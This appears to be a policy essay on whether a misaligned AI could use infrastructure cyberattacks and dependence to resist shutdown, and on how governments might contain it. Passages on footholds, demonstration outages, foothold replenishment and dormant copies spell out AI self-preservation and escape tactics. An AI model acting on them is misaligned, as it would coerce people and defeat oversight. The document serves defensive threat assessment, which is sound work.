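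An AI might avoid some of these difficulties. By running many copies, it could keep more attacks ready than a small team of specialists can. It would also have less reason than a state to fear retaliation. But engineers can repair any flaw they know about, no matter who revealed it. An AI might also find it even harder to reassure people, because they would have to believe that the copy they were negotiating with could speak for all the others.

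### How access loses value

Max Smeets, who studies cyber conflict, argues that cyber weapons are unusually short-lived. Using one can reveal the flaw it depends on, and the software's maker may fix that flaw even if nobody uses the weapon. In *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, he warns that governments buying such tools may feel they must "use it or lose it", since the seller may have sold the same tool to others. That urge makes coercion harder, because coercion requires the attacker to hold back.

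The value doesn't disappear at once, though. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* points out that defenders have to detect the attack, find the flaw, analyse the weapon, and then write and install a fix. Until they finish, the attacker can use the weapon again, sometimes on the same victim. The last step alone can take days, as it did with one of Microsoft's urgent fixes.

New flaws are scarce partly because people can find only so many. IT Brief New Zealand reports that AI models have found flaws that survived years of manual review, and that they can shorten the time needed to turn a flaw into a working attack. An AI might therefore find a new flaw each time it used one up. However, defenders can run similar models on their own software, and once they fix a flaw everywhere, attackers can no longer use it. The attacker would have the advantage with old grid equipment that is hard to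 update.

### Maschmeyer's trilemma and the attacks on Ukraine

Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), argues that hacking is a form of subversion, like planting a spy in a factory, because the attacker secretly turns the victim's own system against it. The attacker has to find a weakness in something other people designed, exploit it unnoticed and keep control long enough to cause the intended effect. Maschmeyer argues that this work forces a trade-off between three things:

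- Speed is how soon the operation produces an effect, counting from the start of preparation.
- Intensity is how badly the operation affects each target and how many targets it affects.
- Control is how fully the attacker commands the system and the effects produced through it.

An attacker who gains speed, scale or control tends to lose some of the other two. Hurried attackers make mistakes, and each extra victim gives somebody another chance to notice the attack. Careful attackers may take years. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, took five years to develop, and an antivirus firm discovered it after it spread beyond its target.

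Maschmeyer tested the idea on five operations against Ukraine that researchers attribute to Russian-sponsored groups. He chose Ukraine because conditions there favoured the attackers, who came from a leading cyber power and knew much of the technology.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect and how it ended | Strategic gain, as Maschmeyer judged it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers failed days before a presidential election; staff restored them from backups within about 20 hours | Negligible |
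| Power companies, 2015 | 19 months | About 230,000 people lost power; staff restored it by hand within six hours | Negligible |
| Kyiv substation, 2016 | 31 months | Part of the city lost power; staff restored it in 75 minutes | Negligible |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Data destroyed in Ukraine and abroad; some of it was never recovered | Measurable |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | A small disruption that spread only as far as intended | Negligible |

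The attackers' mistakes limited several of these operations. In 2014 they overlooked the election commission's backups. In 2016 they didn't realise that the substation's equipment read network addresses in reverse, so some of their commands were nonsense. They were also lucky in 2015, because all the affected power companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier but none had acted on it. NotPetya did the most damage, but its makers gave up control of where it spread.

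Repeating an outage took a lot of preparation in these cases. In 2015 the attackers spent about 2,300 hours preparing for each hour of blackout. At that rate, they would have needed about 2,300 such teams working in rotation to keep the same customers permanently without power. In 2016 the ratio was about 18,000 to one.

The cases are weaker evidence about threats, because Russia neither admitted responsibility nor said what it wanted. Without a demand to meet, Ukraine couldn't have stopped the outages by making a concession.

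Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objects that Maschmeyer's assessment ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replies that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goal becomes more important and urgent. If he is right, an AI that began preparing only when it learned it was about to be shut down would be in a much worse position than one that had prepared for years.

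Preparation time is the part of the trilemma an AI could change most. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to get through AISI's hardest simulated company network. If an AI could prepare a six-hour blackout that quickly, three teams of copies taking turns could keep the power off. This comparison makes the attacks look easier than they would be, because nobody responded to alerts in the simulation and a real utility would try to close each route after an attack. But it shows that the 2,300-to-one ratio depends on how slowly people learn an unfamiliar system.

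An AI might also avoid some of the attackers' mistakes, though Claude Mythos made a serious mistake when it took a real project for part of a test. Maschmeyer's other two limits come from the defenders and would still apply. Attacking more victims raises the chance of discovery, and owners who discover an intruder can act against it. An AI also can't rehearse on the actual grid without risking exposure, so the equipment may behave in ways it didn't expect.

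### Why threats work for ransomware groups

Ransomware groups encrypt an organisation's files and sell it the key, steal files and threaten to publish them, or do both. They make their threats credible by doing the harm first, so a hospital that can't open its patient records knows the attackers aren't bluffing.

Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 2,158 organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees that had suffered an attack in the previous year. Among those whose data the attackers encrypted, 48% paid. Coveware by Veeam, which handles such cases for victims, reports a much lower rate among its clients in *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026). The rate was 19% in the second quarter of 2026, a record low, and 15% for clients whose data was stolen but not encrypted. The Sophos and Coveware rates don't conflict, because Coveware's clients aren't a representative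 sample and include victims of attacks without encryption. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports a similar decline in estimates by Chainalysis, which tracks cryptocurrency payments, from 78.9% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025.

Many victims refuse to pay the ransom because they have a cheaper way to recover. Two-thirds of the organisations with encrypted data in Sophos's survey used backups. Of all the organisations surveyed, 55% recovered fully within a week and 83% within a month, while 3% took more than three months. Help Net Security's *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (2026) reports that large companies took just under three weeks on average to recover.

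Organisations under pressure to restore a public service are more likely to pay a ransom. Among victims with encrypted data, 72% of local and state governments paid, compared with 32% of retailers. Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, paid about $4.4 million within roughly a day of an attack in May 2021. The pipeline was shut for about five days, and the company relied largely on its own backups because the attackers' decryption tool was slow. US authorities later recovered about half the money.

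Governments can also refuse to pay despite serious harm. In 2022 Costa Rica rejected a demand that reached $20 million, although the attack kept its main tax system offline for about two months. The group received no known payment and had broken up by the time the system returned. The state of Berlin refused a demand for 30 bitcoin in 2026. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that the attackers then published about 5.8 terabytes of the state's data, so they could no longer threaten to release it.

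### Why paying might not end an AI's hold

Paying usually ends an encryption case because the victim gets a key and can test it at once. In Sophos's survey, only 2% of organisations with encrypted data recovered none of it by any means. But victims can't verify that stolen files have been deleted. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that when police took down the LockBit group in 2024, they found data it had promised to delete. The South African company MIP Holdings paid a group called The Gentlemen after an attack in June 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports that the group later began extorting MIP's clients.

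Victims have learned from such cases. Coveware estimates that close to a quarter of victims paid in the first of the CL0P group's mass data thefts, in 2021. After the fifth, in late 2025, Coveware reported that these campaigns were becoming less effective (*Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite*, 2026). Repeating a threat can therefore weaken it, if people see that giving in doesn't make them safe.

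An AI's promise to leave a power grid alone would be hard to verify, like a ransomware gang's promise to delete stolen files and unlike a decryption key, which the victim can test. Engineers could search for the AI's footholds, but they couldn't prove that none remained. The AI would also have less reason than a gang to give up its access. A gang that has been paid keeps the money even if the victim then fixes its security, so it loses very little. An AI that demanded to be left running would need its threat for as long as it wanted to run, because people could shut it down once it gave up its footholds.

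The owners would have the same problem. They could promise to stop looking for the AI, but they would have strong reasons to keep looking in secret, and the AI would probably expect that. Neither side could trust a settlement, so each would keep preparing for it to fail. If the AI demanded more computing power, each concession would also make its next threat stronger. An assessor should therefore estimate how much the owners would give up if the AI repeated its demand every month.

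### The AI's own need for electricity and repair

A misaligned AI needs working computers, a power supply to run and cool them, and people to repair both. In Google's London outage the batteries lasted only minutes, and even data centres with working generators need fuel deliveries after a few days. Chips also break. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them due to hardware faults. Software restarted the training after nearly all of them, but people still have to replace broken parts.

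An AI that ran entirely in one region would destroy itself by burning out that region's large transformers, so officials could reasonably suspect that a threat to do so was a bluff. Over several years the AI would also need replacement chips, which would come from factories that depend on trade, transport and skilled staff. A general collapse would therefore harm it even if its own data centre kept power.

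A more limited threat would not be self-defeating. The AI could threaten a 12-hour blackout that its own data centre could survive on generators, or threaten to stop payments while leaving the power on. It could also threaten a grid it didn't use. If it had copies running in Ireland, for instance, it could black out Texas and keep working.

An AI that depends on the grid has less reason to spare it if the AI expects to be removed anyway. Suppose it thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving if it holds back after a refusal, but only a 10% chance if it carries out its threat. Following through would then lower its chances by 80 percentage points. If the owners are already removing it everywhere, its chances might be 12% and 10%, a difference of only 2 points. Officials should therefore not assume during a final clean-up that the AI will spare the grid to protect itself. They also can't assume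 this if the AI has a goal that doesn't require its survival, or if it has set the attack to happen automatically.

### When short outages become lasting leverage

Recoverable disruption becomes lasting leverage if the AI has many independent footholds, can prove that it has them without revealing where they are, and can replace them faster than the owners remove them. The target must also believe that giving in will help.

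The footholds have to be independent because owners can remove related ones all at once, for example by cancelling one supplier's password. If the AI had 200 independent footholds in utilities, the owners could easily miss a few, as the foothold-survival formula shows.

An attacker can prove that it has access by using some of it. An article in War on the Rocks argues that states could make cyber threats work by using zero-day exploits, which rely on flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that an AI has the many footholds it claims. They assume that it could always cause an outage it had announced in advance if it had those footholds, and would succeed 20% of the time if it didn't. One successful demonstration should raise their estimate to about 36%, and three to about 93%. Repeated short outages can therefore make a threat credible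 even if engineers repair every one. But each demonstration probably uses up a foothold and gives investigators evidence that might lead them to others.

Whether the AI can afford this depends on how fast it gains new footholds. Suppose it gains *a* footholds a month and uses up *u*, while the owners find and remove a fraction *f* of its stock. The stock then settles at:

stock = (a − u) ÷ f

If the AI gains 4 a month, uses 1, and the owners remove 20% of its stock each month, it keeps about 15. If the owners search four times as well and remove 80%, it still keeps about 4. But if they block enough routes that it gains only 1 a month, as many as it uses, its stock shrinks towards zero. Blocking routes therefore matters more in the long run than searching harder.

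Repair time determines how often the AI would have to attack. To keep a service down all year, it would need about 1,460 successful attacks if each repair took six hours, but only about six if each took 60 days.

No publicly known intruder has met all these conditions. Volt Typhoon had hidden access to many organisations but never openly threatened to use it. Today's AI agents can gain new footholds quickly but are often too conspicuous to keep them hidden. An AI that combined this speed with the patience of state hackers could plausibly meet the conditions against utilities that take weeks to repair their systems and share few defences.

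## Judging whether people could and would take control back

An AI can keep control without hidden footholds if people have put it in charge and would rather leave it there. Suppose a hospital group lets an AI run its bed allocation, drug orders and staff rotas for five years, then learns that the AI is pursuing its own goals. The group could cancel the AI's login in a minute, but it might not dare to if nobody remembers how to run the wards without it. Lasting control, as defined here, requires that the owners try to end it, so the definition excludes an AI that nobody tries to remove, even though that AI has leverage for as long as the owners hesitate.

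### Why people might hand over control and not take it back

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people in all intellectual abilities. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, an essay that represents its author's views and not the whole institute's, argues that such an AI wouldn't need to seize infrastructure, because people would already be using it to run that infrastructure. Companies connect AI to their systems because it saves money, and they choose the best model they can afford. The first model powerful enough to threaten humanity would therefore probably already be running much of the economy.

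Competition discourages people from checking an AI's decisions. The essay imagines two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One employs a team to study each recommendation before acting on it. The other follows every recommendation without review, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns far more.

Dependence then makes it harmful to go back, and the more useful an AI becomes, the stronger the evidence people need before they switch it off. In another of the essay's examples, a hospital that used to save 100 patients a week saves 200 with AI, so 100 more patients would die each week without it. Suppose an investigation would take four weeks, and leaving a misaligned AI in charge would eventually kill 10,000 people. Switching the AI off to investigate would lead to 400 deaths, which is worthwhile only if the chance of misalignment is above 4%. If the AI saved 300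 extra patients a week instead of 100, the chance would have to be above 12%.

MIRI infers from the response to Thomas Edison's death in 1931 that people would never agree to switch off the internet for three days to stop a threat that many of them thought exaggerated. The US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes in Edison's honour. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead.

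Some infrastructure operators are under less competitive pressure than share traders to skip checks on their AI's decisions. A grid operator or a central bank usually has no rival to take its customers if it does the checks, and regulators can require them. Cloud providers do have rivals, so they are under more pressure to skip the checks.

### Costly shutdowns that went ahead

The Edison proposal is a poor test, because the blackout wouldn't have protected anyone. Societies have accepted much longer shutdowns when they had a stronger reason:

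| What stopped | Who decided | How long | What prompted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil flights in the United States, September 2001 | Air traffic managers | About two days before airlines began flying again | Four hijackings that morning |
| Nearly all internet access in Egypt, January 2011 | The government | Five days | Mass protests against the government |
| All of Japan's nuclear reactors, 2013–2015 | National and local authorities, which held back restarts | Nearly two years | The Fukushima meltdowns of 2011 |
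| Power for more than two million people in California, October 2019 | The utility PG&E | Up to several days | Fires started by its power lines, one of which killed 85 people in 2018 |
| Power for millions of people in Texas, February 2021 | The grid operator | About three days | A winter storm that brought the grid within minutes of collapse |

In its essay, MIRI uses the Texas blackout to show how much harm an outage does, but says it lasted more than two weeks. The cuts ordered by the grid operator lasted about three days. The state counted 246 deaths, although some outside estimates are close to the essay's figure of 700. The operator chose these cuts because a collapse of the whole grid could have lasted weeks. It already had the authority and a procedure, so it didn't have to persuade the public first.

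The response to Covid-19 was slower and far more expensive. The UK ordered its first national lockdown on 23 March 2020, more than seven weeks after its first confirmed cases, and economic output fell by about a fifth in the following quarter. Most other countries also imposed restrictions, although no world authority could order them to. But they acted at different times, which would matter if an AI could move to computers in a country that hadn't acted yet.

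In most of these shutdowns the danger was already visible, and Japan could replace its nuclear power with imported fuel. If an AI were quietly directing a system, officials would have much less to show the public. This list also doesn't show how often people refuse to shut a system down, because it includes only shutdowns that went ahead.

MIRI calls a fast, large-scale response to a rogue AI "realistically impossible". The claim is too strong for one company or country that has prepared an order in advance, but much more plausible for a worldwide shutdown against a threat that experts still dispute.

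An assessor can measure dependence by having staff run the service without the AI and recording how much output drops. Suppose a control room once had 40 trained operators and now has 10, and training a replacement takes 18 months. The owners can switch the AI off in a minute, but they may need 18 months to train enough operators to run the service without it.

### Containing an AI before removing it

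*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes how governments might respond once an AI is operating outside anyone's control. They would first contain it by cutting off what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. They would neutralise it only after that, removing the threat for good. Containment comes first because it limits the damage quickly, even if the AI survives.

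He proposes three classes of containment:

| Class | Reach | Examples | Likely cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating one system, automatic kill switches | Little disruption from the response itself |
| 1 | Some of the infrastructure AI depends on | Closing cloud regions, cutting networks, disabling robots | Severe damage to supply chains if it lasts for days |
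| 2 | Critical infrastructure in general | Cutting power and stopping production | Loss of food, water and medical care, possibly for billions of people |

If officials restored the networks before removing the AI, they would face the same problem again. Gruetzemacher warns that the AI might leave dormant copies on household devices that could restart when the emergency measures ended. The safest remedy would be to keep the networks off indefinitely or replace the equipment, but he doubts that anyone would do so unless the damage had been close to existential.

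This is the eviction problem again, except that everyone has to go without the network until the searches finish. In the earlier foothold example, three searches left a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 footholds survived, and two more reduced it to about 1%. If each search took a week and the shutdown cost $20 billion a day, the last two would cost $280 billion. Leaders would be under great pressure to stop after the third.

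Gruetzemacher recommends different controls for hostile and accidental cases. If an AI resists, officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had verified that relaxing it was safe. For accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, he prefers automatic circuit-breakers. People already accept these elsewhere. Nuclear reactors shut themselves down when readings leave the safe range, and US stock exchanges halted trading for 15 minutes on each of four days in March 2020.

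He wants a compromised circuit-breaker to disconnect the system by default. That would be reasonable for a stock exchange but risky for a hospital's power supply, because an AI could cause an outage just by tampering with the breaker. Circuit-breakers are also better suited to sudden events, and may never trip during what he calls slow capture, in which people lose control over years as they come to depend on AI and forget how to manage without it.

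Gruetzemacher suggests that officials use a class of containment when the incident has done about as much damage as the containment would. An AI that quietly controlled a payment system might do little damage until it was ready to act, so officials also need to count the harm they expect from it.

Gruetzemacher's best answer to MIRI is to make shutdowns less harmful. Stocks of food and medicine, spare power supplies and practised manual procedures would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown and make the threat of one more credible to an AI. These preparations have to keep pace with society's growing dependence on AI. His framework doesn't cover how officials would detect and verify an incident, and he acknowledges that it lacks a discussion of international coordination.

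### Three extreme options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, examines what the US government could do if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world. It covers only measures with worldwide reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so its pessimistic findings don't apply to those.

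The first option was to shut down the internet by disrupting its routing or naming systems, or by disconnecting its cables and exchange points. Most of the largest network companies are probably outside the United States. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the root naming servers are American, but many resolvers would keep working from saved copies for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead of names. There are more than 1,500 exchange points by one count and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, plus satellites and private links. Disabling the busiest exchange points and cables could disrupt most traffic without stopping all of it.

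Vermeer expects an internet shutdown to cause massive economic harm and, at best, to contain the AI. People would then have to organise the AI's removal without the internet. Resolver operators could also ignore a DNS root that a government had switched off, just as they could ignore a captured one.

The second option, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, uses nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce the strongest effects over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, buildings shield the computers inside them, and metal walls without windows can weaken the pulse tenfold. The attack might wreck power grids while an AI survived in protected equipment, leaving people less able to fight it. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

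The third option was to release specialised AI tools. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but nobody has built them for this purpose. A tool that hunts the rogue AI might need as much independence as its target, which could make it another AI that people couldn't control. It would have an advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal what it used.

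Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that governments should focus on prevention and plans agreed before a crisis. Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper and draws on it in his framework, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a RAND exercise about an AI crisis. Each run lasted two hours and used different participants, who played the senior officials advising the US president. By RAND's count, 50 people took part, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix ranged from 11 officials and no analysts in one run to one official and 11 analysts in another.

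In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

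The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

- If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks.

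The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Participants therefore looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. Working out who is responsible can take days even for a company that holds the agents' records, as OpenAI found after the attack on Hugging Face.

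Participants also found that they lacked basic tools. All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and cut off vulnerable infrastructure, but they didn't know which systems to unplug first, whether the government could do it, or what the economic effects would be. They wanted a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, backups for critical services, and a private channel to China already in place. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they needed to coordinate the response. Two groups discussed the public's role and couldn't agree whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

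### What a tabletop exercise can show

Tabletop exercises are good at showing what people would need in a crisis. If four groups ask for a list of systems to unplug and nobody has one, the government should probably write it. RAND uses these games to explore problems that researchers don't yet understand well, and plans to look for trends across many more runs before judging which policies are best.

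The exercise can't show how likely the scenario is or whether a shutdown would work. RAND wrote the story and selected participants for their knowledge or interest. It also told them in the second turn who was responsible, while real officials might never get such a clear answer.

All four groups wanted to shut systems down, which is weak evidence against MIRI's expectation of paralysis. It is weak because the participants were giving advice in a two-hour game, and no real patients lost power as a result. A more demanding exercise would include the hospital managers, company lawyers and foreign governments who would object to a shutdown, and would keep the cause uncertain to the end.

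### Whether safeguards could hold against superintelligence

Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that a superintelligent AI would remain subject to the limits of physics, computation and information theory, even if it might outthink every defender. They suggest that engineers could build defences on those limits, as engineers already do against human attackers. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test and don't claim that any defence would be perfect.

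In one example, an AI called AIvan tries to read a message between two people, Alice and Bob. As AIvan becomes more capable, the defenders store their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals and switch to stronger encryption. They finally resort to a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once.

Suppose the message is 2719 and the pad is 5184. Alice adds the digits in pairs and drops any tens, which gives 7893. AIvan sees 7893, but any four-digit message could have produced it with the right pad. If the pad were 7893, for example, the message would be 0000. All the pads are equally likely, so AIvan learns only the message's length, no matter how intelligent AIvan is.

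AIvan could still try to persuade someone to reveal the pad. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and risks exposing the AI, and that defenders can require several people to approve an action. If an AI had a 30% chance of persuading each of three people independently and needed all three, it would succeed 2.7% of the time. But if it used the same fake emergency on all three, and whatever convinced one would convince the others, its chance could be close to 30%.

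Critics argue that this approach underrates how hard it would be to defend against the threat and how quickly the threat could develop. Stuxnet reached equipment that had no internet connection, and people have defeated many other safeguards by deceiving the staff who operate them. Defenders would also have to protect and keep checking a huge amount of existing equipment, which could take years, and a rapidly improving AI might not leave them that much time. The critics also ask who would pay for this work while many leaders remain unconvinced of the danger. They accept that requiring several people to agree could make persuasion harder, and that infrastructure defences would also help against human attackers who misuse AI.

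Both sides could be right, because a limit can be absolute while the equipment around it is badly designed. A one-time pad protects a message, for example, but a grid also needs trustworthy meters, relays and operators. Optimism is therefore best justified for narrow safeguards, such as a switch that only a person on site can operate or a backup that isn't connected to any network. Owners can install some of these now, but protecting a whole country's infrastructure this way is a much bigger project, and nobody has shown that it could be finished in time.

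### What governments had in place by late 2026

Most of the emergency powers under discussion in the United States in late 2026 were still proposals. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* lists three bills introduced in Congress between July and September. The AI Kill Switch Act would force developers to slow, suspend or shut down AI systems that risked causing catastrophic damage. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) adds that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, and that it had stalled by September. On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to hurry through a different bill, the AI Emergency Button Act.

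In November, officials in California recommended that the state be able to halt a model immediately if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect before a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, developers would also have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, and independent experts would test these regularly. Developers would have 48 hours to report serious incidents instead of 15 days, and 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. The state admits in its report that it would be hard to stop models already running on outside servers.

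California's legislature would have to approve the plan. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* noted on 23 November that none of three current proposals from California and Congress had become law. It also asked whether anyone had tested the procedures or defined the evidence that would trigger them.

The UK was also still debating new powers. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords called for emergency shutdown powers in September. *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (Mondaq, 2026) describes a private member's bill, introduced the same month, that would ban superintelligent AI. Such bills rarely pass without government support, and a ban wouldn't show officials how to stop an AI that already existed.

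In the United States, CISA leads the civilian response to a cyberattack, and a group from several agencies meets to coordinate the response in a national emergency. But CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* points out that CISA has no clear power to give other agencies orders, and that private companies own most critical infrastructure and usually don't have to cooperate.

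Cutting the power may also be harder than it sounds. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough, even for a moderately dangerous AI on hardware they could identify. If the company refused to act, the government would probably have to go to court. Officials might not know where the AI was running, and in two recent events data centres that lost their grid connection kept working on backup power. The paper criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how anyone would do it. An assessor can start by asking a data centre's owner who would switch off the backup generators and whether that person has ever practised it.
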